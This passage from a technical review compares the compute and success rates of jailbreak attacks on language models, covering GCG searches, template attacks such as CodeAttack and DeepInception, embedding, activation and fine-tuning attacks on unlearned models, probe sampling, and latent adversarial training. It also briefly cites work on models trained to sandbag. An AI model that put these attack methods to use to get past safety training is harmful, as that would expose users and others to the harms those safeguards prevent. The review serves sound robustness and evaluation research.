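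The compute GCG needed to reach 50% risk rose about 20-fold from the smallest model to the largest, and the compute templates needed rose 2.8-fold. The ratios were almost the same on JailbreakBench, another collection of harmful requests, though the two collections share some requests.

The larger model has roughly 15 times as many parameters, so each search step takes roughly 15 times as much compute. Most of the 20-fold rise would therefore have occurred even if both models had been fooled after the same number of steps, and it doesn't show that the larger model is 20 times harder to fool. The success rate after ten steps, which fell from 99% to 73%, is better evidence of a difference in robustness.

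These searches were also very short, with GCG reaching 50% risk on the largest model after only about two steps, since each step takes about 183 TFLOPs by the formula. The first string GCG tries is just the request followed by exclamation marks, so some of these requests hardly needed an attack. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG for 250 steps. We can learn little from the Qwen2.5 results about how the compute needed to break the hardest requests grows with model size.

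For templates, the compute used by the target model must have grown much faster than the 2.8-fold rise in the total. Each attempt takes one reply from the target model and one verdict from the judge. On the smallest model, a 250-token reply takes 0.25 TFLOPs, so even ten attempts, the most allowed, would take only 2.5 of the 8.2 TFLOPs. Most of that total must come from the judge, which is the same size whatever the target.

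This problem does not affect the success rates, which show that model size gave little protection against templates. On the largest model, templates succeeded on 94% of requests and GCG on 73%, although GCG took about 18 times as much compute to reach 50% risk.

Other comparisons of small and large models are harder to interpret. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, report that GCG's success rate fell from 62.6% on a model with 0.5 billion parameters to 39.9% at 1 billion and 4.0% at 20 billion. They attribute the fall to size, but the three models (Qwen2.5, Llama 3.2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b) also differ in how they were trained. The search was also fairly weak, with 200 steps of 100 candidates each.

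He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, tested gpt-oss-20b with CodeAttack, a set of eight ready-made templates that hide a request inside a programming task. For 89.5% of HarmBench requests, at least one template worked, which suggests that the model is far from safe. Tan and colleagues used different requests and a different judge, but those differences can hardly explain the whole gap between 4.0% and 89.5%.

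He and colleagues also compared different sizes of the same model. CodeAttack succeeded on 95.5% of requests with Llama 3.1 8B and 96.0% with Llama 3.1 70B. DeepInception, which wraps the request in layers of fiction, succeeded on 56.5% with the 8B model but only 3.5% with the 70B model. Both sets of templates did worse on gpt-oss-120b than on gpt-oss-20b. A tester who used only DeepInception would conclude that size makes Llama 3.1 much safer, which the CodeAttack results don't support.

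A defence can also raise the compute needed for an attack without making the model safer. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with filters that reject unnatural text. One filter looks up how common each pair of neighbouring tokens is in ordinary writing, which takes almost no compute. Another uses the target model to measure how unlikely the text is, so an attacker has to run the model to check each candidate.

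Boreiko and colleagues adapted an attack based on random search to each filter and ran it on Llama 2 7B with 50 HarmBench requests. It succeeded on 62% of requests with either filter, but the median compute was 5.2 × 10^16 FLOPs with the first and 2.3 × 10^17 with the second. A tester with a fixed compute budget between those figures would have judged the second filter safer. The researchers call this a false sense of robustness.

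### Attack compute and training compute

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) covered a far wider range of model sizes. It used Pythia models from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, all trained on the same data, and Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion.

They turned most of these models into classifiers, because a classifier's answer is either right or wrong and needs no judge. Four of the six classification tasks were to recognise spam, tell whether a film review is positive, check whether two passwords match, and say which of two words is longer. In the other two, called Helpful and Harmless, the model had to pick the better of two conversations. A seventh task tested whether chat versions of Qwen2.5 refuse harmful requests. GCG could add ten tokens to each input and tested 128 candidates per step. The success rate counts only inputs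 that the model had handled correctly before the attack.

Larger models were sometimes more robust. On film reviews, GCG succeeded on almost every input with the smallest Pythia model and on less than 20% with the largest. But on spam, increasing the model from 124 million to 6.7 billion parameters raised the attack's success rate, and size made no difference on the word length task. For Qwen2.5, size seemed to help on film reviews and Harmless but not on spam. The refusal task was the only one where robustness improved with every increase in size. Howe and colleagues suspect that this is because the chat models had already had safety training, which larger models learn from more efficiently.

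Attacks on larger Pythia models consistently needed more steps to reach a given success rate, but attacks on Qwen2.5 models of different sizes needed about the same number. Larger models always took more FLOPs to attack, so for Qwen2.5 nearly all of that increase must come from the compute per step.

To compare sizes fairly, Howe and colleagues divide the compute for attacking one input by the compute for pretraining, the long first stage of a model's training. Pretraining takes about 6 × N × D FLOPs, where D is the number of training tokens. By the same rules of thumb, a GCG step with 128 candidates takes about 262 × N × L. The number of parameters cancels:

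share of pretraining per step ≈ 262 × L / (6 × D)

For an input of 100 tokens and Pythia's 300 billion training tokens, each step takes about 1.5 × 10^-8 of the pretraining compute, so 69 steps take about a millionth. This share is the same for every Pythia model. Howe and colleagues used this rule to correct the compute for the 11.6-billion model on spam, which a bug had undercounted. The shares are not comparable between model families. Howe and colleagues estimate that the larger Qwen2.5 models had 10.5 trillion training tokens, 35 times as many as Pythia, so for them the share for 69 steps is 1/35 as large, although the attack is no easier to run.

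Success grew smoothly with attack compute in both families. Let p be the success rate and C the compute. They found that the odds of success, p / (1 − p), roughly follow a power law:

p / (1 − p) ≈ b × C^a

If a is 1, doubling the compute doubles the odds, which raises a success rate of 10% to about 18%. If a is 0.5, doubling the compute multiplies the odds by 1.41, which raises 10% to about 14%. Larger models usually had a smaller a, though there were exceptions, and Howe and colleagues warn that the fitted lines are misleading in at least one case. A smooth curve lets a tester with little compute run a short attack and get some idea of what a longer one would find. It also means that there is no threshold number of steps beyond which a model is safe.

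Howe and colleagues then trained the models against the attack. In each round they ran GCG on 200 more inputs, added the results to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. Before this training, an attack on Pythia that used a millionth of the pretraining compute succeeded on about half of the inputs in the spam task. After adversarial training that used 0.001% of the pretraining compute, the same attack succeeded on fewer than 10%. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more FLOPs than small ones to reach the same robustness.

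Howe and colleagues also examined whether a developer can keep ahead of an attacker when both use more compute. They plotted the compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate against the compute used for adversarial training, both on logarithmic scales. A slope of 1 would mean that doubling the training compute doubles the compute an attacker needs. The slope was below 1 for every model size they studied. With a slope of 0.5, for example, an attacker would need only 41% more compute each time the developer doubled the training compute. The developer was at an even greater disadvantage when the attack differed from the one used in training.

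For the same training compute, larger models took more compute to attack. Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if this trend continues to sufficiently large models, but this is an extrapolation, because none of the models they tested had reached that point. The plot also shows the attacker's compute for a single input, whereas the developer's training covers every input. An attacker who wants thousands of successes needs much more compute than one who needs only one.

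### Templates that someone else paid for

Ehghaghi and colleagues count the compute for the reply and the judge in both template attacks and GCG. For GCG, they also count the search that produced the string. But someone had to find the templates by writing prompts, trying them on models and discarding the ones that failed. The 22.8 TFLOPs for the largest Qwen2.5 model doesn't include that work.

The search time recorded for the same string can be hours or zero, depending on who ran the search. *Sockpuppetting* also used GCG to find universal suffixes, each a single added string meant to work on many requests. This took 4 to 6 A100 hours per model, or about three minutes per request when spread over 100 requests. If somebody then publishes the suffix, the next tester can use it as a template and will record no search time.

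Counting calls to the target model instead of FLOPs doesn't solve this. He and colleagues count calls because nobody outside the company knows how many FLOPs a closed model uses, and because an outside attacker may run out of access before running out of compute. Companies limit the number of requests and may suspend an account that keeps sending harmful ones. CodeAttack succeeded on 90.7% of requests on average across five models, with at most eight calls per request, while PAIR succeeded on 60.8% with up to 100. The best attack they compared, ReNeLLM, succeeded on 98.7% with only 3.9 calls on average, but that count excludes calls to a second model that rewrites the requests, which He and colleagues track separately. There is no similar record of the work people did to write CodeAttack's templates.

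*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) comes closer to a full price. It estimates what an attacker would expect to pay to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on at least a set share of the requests in an area such as cybercrime:

expected cost ≈ price per attempt × candidates tried before success × attempts per candidate

Suppose an attempt costs one cent, one candidate in 200 works widely enough, and it takes 50 attempts to be sure about a candidate. The expected cost of finding one that works is $100. An attacker who drops each bad candidate after five attempts would pay only about $10. These estimates include the cost of searching through a pool of candidates, but still not the cost of writing the pool.

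A developer who wants failing inputs for a new model can use published templates with almost no compute, so it makes sense to run them before a search that takes far more. But the small amount of compute they need is a misleading measure of how hard the model is to break. If the developer trained the model to refuse the eight known templates, the template attack would fail at any compute budget. An attacker would then have to find a ninth template, and the compute used to run the first eight doesn't indicate how much effort that would take.

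## Attacks on embeddings, activations and weights as cautious estimates

A tester who has the model's weights can avoid GCG's long search through candidate tokens. A language model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The rest of the model works only with these numbers, so the tester can adjust them directly and by small amounts, like the pixels of a picture. A user couldn't type the result, because the adjusted numbers almost never match the embedding of a real token.

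The tester can also change the vectors that later layers compute, or the weights themselves. It is harder to infer from the success of these attacks what ordinary users could do.

### Why vectors take less compute to search

Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, append a few extra vectors e to the embeddings of a request and repeat one update:

e(k+1) = e(k) − α · sign(∇L(e(k)))

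The loss L is low when the model is likely to begin with the answer the attacker wants, and α is the step size. This is the PGD step with the sign reversed, because the attacker now wants to lower the loss. It has no projection because Schwinn and colleagues set no limit on the change. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass and changes every number in every added vector, whereas a GCG step changes a single token.

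In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023), an attack of this kind made Llama 2 7B Chat begin the target answer to every harmful request in a set. It needed an average of 8.8 forward and backward passes, which use about as much compute as 18 forward passes, or a seventh of a single GCG step with 128 candidates.

Searching over tokens is also hard in theory. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding the best token prompt of limited length is NP-hard, even for a single question and answer. Unless P equals NP, no algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. The proof uses specially constructed models, so it doesn't show that ordinary models are hard to attack.

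*Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) measures how much more control an attacker gets from changing activation vectors than from changing tokens. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries about 16 bits, while a vector of 512 16-bit numbers can hold 8,192 bits. Fort tried to make a model with 70 million parameters produce an exact text chosen in advance. To fix one output token, the attacker had to control about eight input tokens, but only 1/24 of one token's activation vector, which is about 190 times less.

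### What each attack changes

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared six tampering attacks with five attacks on the input. Its embedding and activation attacks leave the weights unchanged. The embedding attack changes the vectors of a fixed instruction placed before every question, and the activation attack does the same to the vectors at the model's fifth layer.

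Pruning scores each weight by its size and the size of the values it multiplies, then sets the lowest-scoring 15% to zero. It needs no gradients and no harmful text.

Fine-tuning continues the model's training for a few steps. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, while LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. Che and colleagues ran both on biology papers. They also ran LoRA on ordinary Wikipedia text. They call this benign fine-tuning because the text contains nothing the attacker is after.

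| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 5,120–25,600 | 10–50 |
| AutoPrompt (an older gradient-guided token search) | 2,560–12,800 | 10–50 |
| PAIR | 1,920 | 0 |
| BEAST (a token search without gradients) | 630 | 0 |
| Handwritten prompt | 0 | 0 |
| Embedding attack | 600 | 600 |
| Activation attack | 600 | 600 |
| Pruning | 224 | 0 |
| Each kind of fine-tuning | 1–16 | 1–16 |

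These pass counts understate the compute that fine-tuning needs. Che and colleagues list some runs with 25 or 50 steps, although their table of passes stops at 16. Each fine-tuning pass also handles a batch of 8 to 64 examples of up to 512 tokens each. By the usual estimate, 50 steps with eight full-length examples take about 10^16 FLOPs on a model with 8 billion parameters. GCG with 25,600 forward passes takes about 4 × 10^16 FLOPs if each pass handles 100 tokens. Fine-tuning then needs about a quarter of GCG's compute, although it makes only 1/256 as many passes. The embedding and activation attacks need more passes than BEAST.

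A thorough tester would also try many settings. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran 40 trials for each pair of attack and model, which takes about 40 times the compute of a single trial.

### The safety-margin argument

Che and colleagues propose testing language models with an attacker who has more power than any user, much as engineers design buildings to withstand several times the load they expect. If this attacker fails, users should fail too.

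The core of the argument is mathematically sound. Every string of 20 tokens corresponds to a list of 20 embedding vectors, so the worst result over all lists of 20 vectors is at least as bad as the worst over all strings of 20 tokens. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021) extends this order by one step, ranking token prompts as less expressive than free embeddings, and free embeddings as less expressive than vectors added at every layer.

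The connection between prompts and weights is looser. *Learning without training* (2025) shows that a prompt affects part of a transformer, the standard design for language models, in the same way as a simple change to one of its weight matrices. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the result to every token position and every layer. But the equivalent change depends on the token and the question, whereas fine-tuning makes one change for all inputs.

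The guarantee also requires a complete search, which no practical attack performs. Gradient steps can miss the worst point in E. Che and colleagues limited the size of their embedding changes and applied them to one fixed passage, so their attack could not reach every string a user might type. A few steps of fine-tuning reach only a tiny part of the possible weights. Researchers therefore have to measure whether tampering attacks do more damage than prompts.

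An estimate that errs on the high side is most useful when it comes out low. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity before releasing its weights. The fine-tuned model still performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" capability level in both areas, and this contributed to the decision to release. Fine-tuning was more than a surrogate here, since anyone who downloads the weights can do it.

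### Sixty-five models trained to forget

Che and colleagues compared tampering attacks with prompt attacks on models that had undergone unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, to remove biology knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. They saved eight versions from different points in each training run and added one published model, for a total of 65. They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions, so guessing would get about 25% right.

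The table shows the best version from each method. The last column is a conversation score, which falls when a model can no longer write fluently.

| Model | Correct, no attack | Correct, best input attack | Correct, best tampering attack | Conversation (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.13 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
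| RMU with adversarial training on activations | 32% | 39% | 64% | 0.71 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 0.71 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| Representation rerouting (circuit breakers) | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 0.78 |

The stronger of the two attacks that fine-tuned the model on biology text did at least as well as the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models. Che and colleagues then tried an input attack that the UK AI Security Institute had kept private from most of the team. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65.

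This supports using fine-tuning as a cautious estimate, but the estimate is very loose. Against representation rerouting, the best prompt raised the score by 2 percentage points, while the best tampering attack raised it by 40. A tester who took the 40-point increase as the risk from users would greatly overestimate that risk.

The best tampering result is also a poor guide to how the methods rank in vulnerability to prompts. For the eight methods in the table, the rank correlation between the last two accuracy columns is about −0.16, or about 0.31 if one compares the rise in accuracy instead. Eight methods are too few for a precise figure, but the mismatch is clear for RMU, which is the second most resistant method under tampering and the third most vulnerable to prompts.

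The success of gentler attacks correlated more closely with that of the input attacks. Over all 65 models, the success rates of the embedding attack, the activation attack, pruning and benign fine-tuning correlated with that of the best input attack. Correlations with the success of the institute's private attack were weaker, and were clear only for pruning and benign fine-tuning. Cautious estimates and predictions of input-attack success may therefore require different tampering attacks.

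Tampering results also helped a little when Che and colleagues already had results from input attacks. They predicted each model's worst case under input attacks from the results of four attacks, and tested the prediction on unlearning methods left out of the fitting. The best set of four input attacks gave a correlation of 0.77, and the best set that could include tampering attacks gave 0.83. (The caption of the matching figure describes the measure as R², the share of variation explained, instead of a correlation.)

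Some of that gain may come from having more sets to choose from. Five input attacks give only five possible sets of four, but adding six tampering attacks raises that to 330. Tampering attacks did not consistently help predict the average success of input attacks.

### What three components explain

Che and colleagues put their results in a table with a row for each of the 65 models and a column for each of the 11 attacks. They then used principal component analysis to look for a few combinations of columns that account for most of the differences between rows. If all the attacks rose and fell together, one component would explain all of the variation. Three components explained 89% of it.

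So the 11 results overlap a good deal, and a tester who has run a few well-chosen attacks on models of this kind can roughly predict the rest. The overlap doesn't establish that the attacks exploit related mechanisms, although Che and colleagues infer this in their main text.

Attacks can succeed together because of how the models were sampled. Early in an unlearning run, a model has lost little knowledge, so no attack has much to recover. Later there is more to recover, so several attacks may improve together even if they work differently. Che and colleagues reduced this effect by giving more weight to models with better unlearning scores, but didn't remove it.

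The 89% may also be uninformative about prompts. The procedure does not rescale each attack's results, so attacks whose results vary most have the most influence. In the table above, the best input attack raises the score of an unlearned model by 1 to 14 points, and the best tampering attack raises it by 8 to 47. Much of the difference between input attacks could therefore lie in the remaining 11%.

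The input attacks had correlations of 0.78 to 0.97 with one another, while the tampering attacks had weaker and more varied correlations. In an appendix, Che and colleagues take this as a sign that tampering works through different mechanisms. Showing that attacks share a cause would require a different experiment, such as repairing the fault that one attack exploits and checking whether the others stop working.

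Results are less consistent across a wider range of attacks and models. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) ran 30 jailbreaks on ten models and found that their success varied widely, even on newer models. Some models resisted most of the attacks but failed badly against a few, which an overall robustness score would hide.

### Where the margin fails

The original model in the table, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, is an exception to the safety margin. The best prompt raised its score to 75%, but the best tampering attack reached only 71%, because the model had no lost knowledge for fine-tuning to recover. The institute's attack also beat fine-tuning on five of the 65 unlearned models. The 65 models all come from one original, and most differ from another in the set only by some further training, so they provide much less evidence than 65 independent models would.

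The margin is also less certain on other tasks. Success in raising WMDP-Bio scores was only weakly related to results on the institute's own test of biology knowledge, except for pruning and benign fine-tuning.

Che and colleagues repeated the comparison with jailbreaks on nine published variants of the same Llama model. Fine-tuning beat the best of the five input attacks on eight of them, and the exception was a variant trained to comply with everything. However, the success of tampering attacks did not reliably correlate with that of the five input attacks, and nine models are too few to settle whether a correlation exists. Cascade, a commercial attack that works over several turns of conversation, generally did at least as well as the tampering attacks. Tampering is supposed to make an attacker stronger, but these attacks were limited to a single turn, while an ordinary user can take several.

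For refusals, fine-tuning may be too strong to tell models apart. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open models with nine tampering attacks and scored harmful answers from 0 to 1. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack that lowered its score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. The models included a version of Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers, a defence that did much to protect such a model against GCG in Beyer and colleagues' experiments. The embedding attack was comparatively mild on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

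Hossain and colleagues also attacked two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, by fine-tuning them, and succeeded on both, so vulnerability to tampering isn't limited to one base model. Their experiments don't show whether the success of tampering predicts the success of prompt attacks on those models.

A broken model can give misleading results in either direction. When Hossain and colleagues removed the limit on how much ability the model could lose, the most harmful setting for Qwen3-8B cut its score on the knowledge test from 59% to 18%, so its harmful answers may have been of little use to anyone.

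Damage to a model's general behaviour can also make it look resistant to tampering. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrained 11 unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Two versions that had changed mainly on the forgotten topics recovered 27 and 30 percentage points, while versions whose general behaviour had collapsed recovered little. TAR, in the table above, may be a similar case, since it resisted tampering best but could hardly hold a conversation.

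### Restoring knowledge or teaching it

A tampering attack can also raise a false alarm by putting information into the model. In *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) searched for added vectors that would make a model produce answers about invented writers. Llama 2 needed about three vectors per answer whether it had learned the facts, learned and then unlearned them, or never seen them. A single vector could hold enough information to make a model produce 150 random characters, so the answer can come from the attack instead of the model.

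Che and colleagues guarded against this by requiring one attack to work on many questions, including ones the search had not used. Such an attack can't simply contain the answers, but it may still improve the model's test-taking skills. According to *Deep Ignorance* (2025), always choosing the longest option scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, more than any unlearned model in the table above scored under the best input attack. Seven of the eight methods scored well above 46% under tampering, so choosing the longest option can't alone explain those results.

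*Deep Ignorance* also provides the best control, a set of 6.9-billion-parameter models trained on data filtered to remove hazardous biology. Activation attacks were surprisingly effective on these models in multiple-choice tests. The attacks failed when the models had to judge each answer without seeing the other options, which suggests that they had improved the models' test technique rather than their knowledge of biology.

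Fine-tuning gave a much more reassuring result. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of hazardous biology text, about 1,500 times as much text as Che and colleagues used in a 50-step run. This suggests that brief fine-tuning can't teach the subject. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text left the filtered models' hazardous knowledge unchanged, but it soon undid circuit breakers in models that had learned the material.

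Che and colleagues found equally strong signs of restoration. A single step of full fine-tuning on 64 examples from harmless biology papers raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. That step is very unlikely to have taught that much hazardous biology.

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, are more sceptical. They fine-tuned a small model on multiple-choice questions about invented writers, and its score on questions about other invented writers rose too. The model can't have learned those answers, so the questions must contain patterns that help with guessing.

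They also have doubts about token attacks. One string of 100 tokens restored accuracy on WMDP-Bio to about 55%. A string that long can hold about 1,500 bits, and they estimate that the correct answers would take about 1,430, so the string might be supplying the answers. This seems unlikely, because the search used fewer than ten questions and had no access to the answers to the rest.

In another, more convincing result, an unlearned model given an optimised string scored 53.9% when they compared the probabilities of the letters A to D, but only 26.3% when it had to write out its answer. A tester who used only the first format would greatly overestimate what a user could get from the model.

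Better experiments can distinguish restoring knowledge from teaching it again. In *Erase or Hide?* (2025), the attack retrains an unlearned model on 10% or 30% of the forgotten facts and tests it on the rest. If the model recovers facts it wasn't retrained on, that is evidence that it still held them, provided the questions don't share patterns like those Feng and colleagues found.

A control model helps here too. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, found that training on one correct example restored the full performance of models made to underperform, but sometimes also improved normal models.

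*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure based on how fast a model improves. For each training example, the measure subtracts the final model's average loss on new examples from the model's loss just before training on that example, then adds up the differences.

Suppose a model starts with a loss of 2 bits per question, equivalent to guessing among four options, and ends at 0.1 bits after 100 questions. If the loss drops to 0.1 after one question, the total loss above that final level is 1.9 bits, far too little for the training to have taught the model a body of facts. If the loss falls steadily over all 100 questions, the total is about 95 bits, which looks more like teaching. Donoway and colleagues develop the measure with toy models, so it still needs testing on cases like unlearning.

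Prompts may be unable to elicit even knowledge that the model certainly has. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much ability models lose under 28 jailbreaks. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its benchmark performance on average, but the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% at its highest thinking setting. Fine-tuning may therefore overstate what a jailbreak can obtain from a weaker model. It is less likely to give a false alarm for the strongest models, because successful jailbreaks already give access to almost everything they can do.

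## A smaller model inside the search

A tester who needs text that makes the target model fail still has to search over tokens, and GCG uses nearly all of its compute to test candidate strings on that model. A smaller model can do most of the screening, and the tester can then use the target model to choose from the remaining candidates.

### Probe sampling

Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling*, add a small "draft" model to GCG. With 512 candidates, each step runs as follows:

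1. The draft model computes a loss for all 512 candidates.
2. The target model does the same for 32 of them, chosen at random. The rank correlation between the two models' losses on these 32 is the agreement score, α.
3. The attack keeps the (1 − α) × 512 / 8 candidates with the lowest draft loss.
4. The target model scores those too, and the attack takes the string with the lowest target loss out of all that the target has scored.

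Zhao and colleagues used GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, as the draft for Llama 2 7B Chat. The average agreement was 0.45, which keeps 35 candidates. The target therefore runs on about 67 strings per step instead of 512, and the 512 draft passes take about as much compute as nine target passes. With GCG's gradient included, compute should fall by a factor of about 6.5. They report a factor of 5, from 202.3 to 40.7 TFLOPs per step. Running time fell by a factor of 3.5, from 9.2 to 2.6 seconds.

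With the smaller model, the attack's success rate rose from 69% to 81% on 100 requests from AdvBench, another collection of harmful requests. The rise is only about twice its standard error, and the test counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the added randomness helps a greedy search escape dead ends. Simulated annealing, an older technique that sometimes accepts a worse string, made steps 3.4 times faster without a second model, with a 68% success rate. Combining the two methods made steps 5.6 times faster, with a 74% success rate.

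### Choosing the draft model

Zhao and colleagues compared seven draft models on a separate set of 100 requests. Plain GCG succeeded on 66% of these requests and took 9.16 seconds per step.

| Draft model | Parameters | Average agreement | Attack success | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 0.45 | 85% | 2.60 |
| GPT-Neo | 125 million | 0.51 | 81% | 2.82 |
| Flan-T5 | 248 million | 0.61 | 57% | 3.89 |
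| BART | 406 million | 0.46 | 76% | 2.93 |
| TinyLlama | 1.1 billion | 0.52 | 72% | 3.38 |
| Phi | 1.3 billion | 0.52 | 82% | 4.83 |
| Sheared-LLaMA | 1.3 billion | 0.35 | 91% | 3.93 |

(The last three ran on two GPUs, the others on one.)

Drafts that agree more with the target tend to work less well, contrary to what one would expect. The rank correlation between agreement and success is about −0.8. Flan-T5 has the highest agreement and was the only draft to do worse than plain GCG. Sheared-LLaMA, a pruned version of Llama 2, has the lowest agreement and did best.

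Part of the reason may be that the attack discards more candidates when agreement is high. It keeps about 25 with Flan-T5 and 42 with Sheared-LLaMA. The agreement score also measures the wrong thing, because it covers the order of 32 random candidates, while GCG only needs the best candidate to be kept. A draft model can order the mediocre candidates correctly and still discard the best one.

The agreement values are hard to interpret because the paper's formula and its published code differ. The printed formula has a 3 where Spearman's has a 6, so unrelated rankings average 0.5 instead of 0. If the table's values came from that formula, GPT-2's 0.45 would be no better than chance. The code uses the ordinary Spearman correlation, which would make 0.45 a moderate agreement.

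Zhao and colleagues argue that agreement has to be measured at each step because it varies, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 for GPT-2. But a sample of 32 would produce a spread of about 0.15 even if the true agreement never changed. When they fixed α at 0, so that the attack always kept 64 candidates, success was 81% and a step took 3.01 seconds, compared with 85% success and 2.60 seconds per step when they used the measured score. Measuring agreement saved about 0.4 seconds per step, but any gain in success was too small to establish with 100 requests.

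How much the attack relies on the draft model matters more. With a divisor of 64 instead of 8, the search kept only four or five candidates, and success dropped to 60%. A run that tested 67 random candidates without the draft model would show how much of the benefit comes from testing fewer strings. The draft model must contribute something, because the gap between 57% and 91% is far too large to be chance.

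Measuring agreement had a clearer benefit in an earlier attack on image classifiers. In *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019) could query the target network for its loss but not its gradient, so they used a gradient from another network. To see how far to trust it, they estimated the cosine between this borrowed gradient and the true one, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. They measured how steeply the target's loss rose when they moved the picture slightly along the borrowed gradient, then divided that by the steepest possible rise, which they estimated from ten random moves.

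Even a tiny cosine between the surrogate's gradient and the true one is useful, because a random direction is almost no help in a picture with 270,000 input values. If the attack would otherwise use 50 queries to estimate the gradient, the formula uses the surrogate's gradient unchanged once the cosine reaches 0.019. Against the Inception-v3 network, successful attacks took an average of 1,309 queries without the surrogate's gradient, 1,021 with the better of two fixed weights, and 745 with the weight set by measurement. The surrogate's gradient became less useful as the attack went on, so any fixed weight would have been wrong for part of the search.

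### Adversarial training on activations

A developer who trains a model against attacks has to run a new attack for every batch of examples, so savings in the attack add up. Latent adversarial training (LAT) avoids the token search by attacking activations. Write the model as g(f(x)), where f computes the activations at some layer and g turns them into an output. For each example, PGD looks for the worst change δ to the activations within a size limit, and the training step then adjusts the weights θ so that the model gives the right output y anyway:

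min over θ of [ max over δ of L(g(f(x) + δ), y) ]

*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) uses an attack that only pushes the model away from the right output, so the developer needs no examples of the failure. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) instead uses an attack that pushes the model towards a particular harmful answer.

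Sheshadri and colleagues found that training Llama 2 7B on GCG attacks took 6,558 times as many forward and backward passes as ordinary refusal training, while training on embedding and activation attacks took nine times as many. The second method used about 1/36 as many GPU hours as the first. It also protects against adversarial text that the model never saw in training. GCG succeeded on 19.7% of requests to Llama 3 8B before any of this training, 3.9% after refusal training alone, and 0.9% after refusal training with embedding and activation attacks. The model scored 61.3% on a general knowledge test after training with these attacks and 63.9% without them.

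### A pruned copy of the model

In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried to further reduce the compute LAT needs, in language models used to classify film reviews and spam. Their attack takes eight PGD steps on every batch, which account for about two-thirds of LAT's compute. They run those steps on a smaller copy of the model, then train the full model with the resulting δ applied.

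The copy is the original model with a quarter of the neurons removed from its MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process each token separately. An MLP block expands a token's vector into a longer list of numbers, one per neuron, and then compresses it again. Removing a neuron removes the weights leading into and out of it.

Which neurons go depends on a score, summed over the tokens of a small set of ordinary training examples:

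score of neuron j = Σ | a_j × ∂L/∂a_j |

Here a_j is the neuron's activation. The product estimates how much the loss would change if the activation dropped to zero. A neuron with activation 2 and gradient 0.1 scores 0.2, higher than a more active neuron with activation 5 and gradient 0.01, which scores 0.05. He, Lin and colleagues rank the neurons of all layers together and keep the top three-quarters. They also prove, under assumptions about how closely the copy's gradients follow the full model's, that the combined scores of the missing neurons at each attack step limit the progress lost at that step.

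The defence depended heavily on which neurons were chosen. In one experiment, Pythia 1.4B was trained on film reviews three times, each time with a different copy of the model that was missing a quarter of its neurons. GCG then succeeded against the full model on 33% of reviews when the neurons had been chosen using the scores, and on 95% when they had been chosen at random. Keeping the neurons whose activity differed most between positive and negative reviews gave 97%, the same as no defence.

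### What removing a quarter of the neurons can save

MLP blocks hold about two-thirds of the parameters, so removing a quarter of their neurons makes the copy only one-sixth smaller. The attack uses two-thirds of LAT's compute, so the total saving is 2/3 × 1/6, or about 11%. He, Lin and colleagues report a saving of about 20%.

The difference comes partly from their second change. They leave the original weights alone and train only a small correction to the activations at one layer, with at most 0.02% as many parameters as the model. This makes the training step itself cheaper, so the attack becomes a larger share of what remains. The formulas in their appendix give these figures for Pythia, in TFLOPs per example of 512 tokens:

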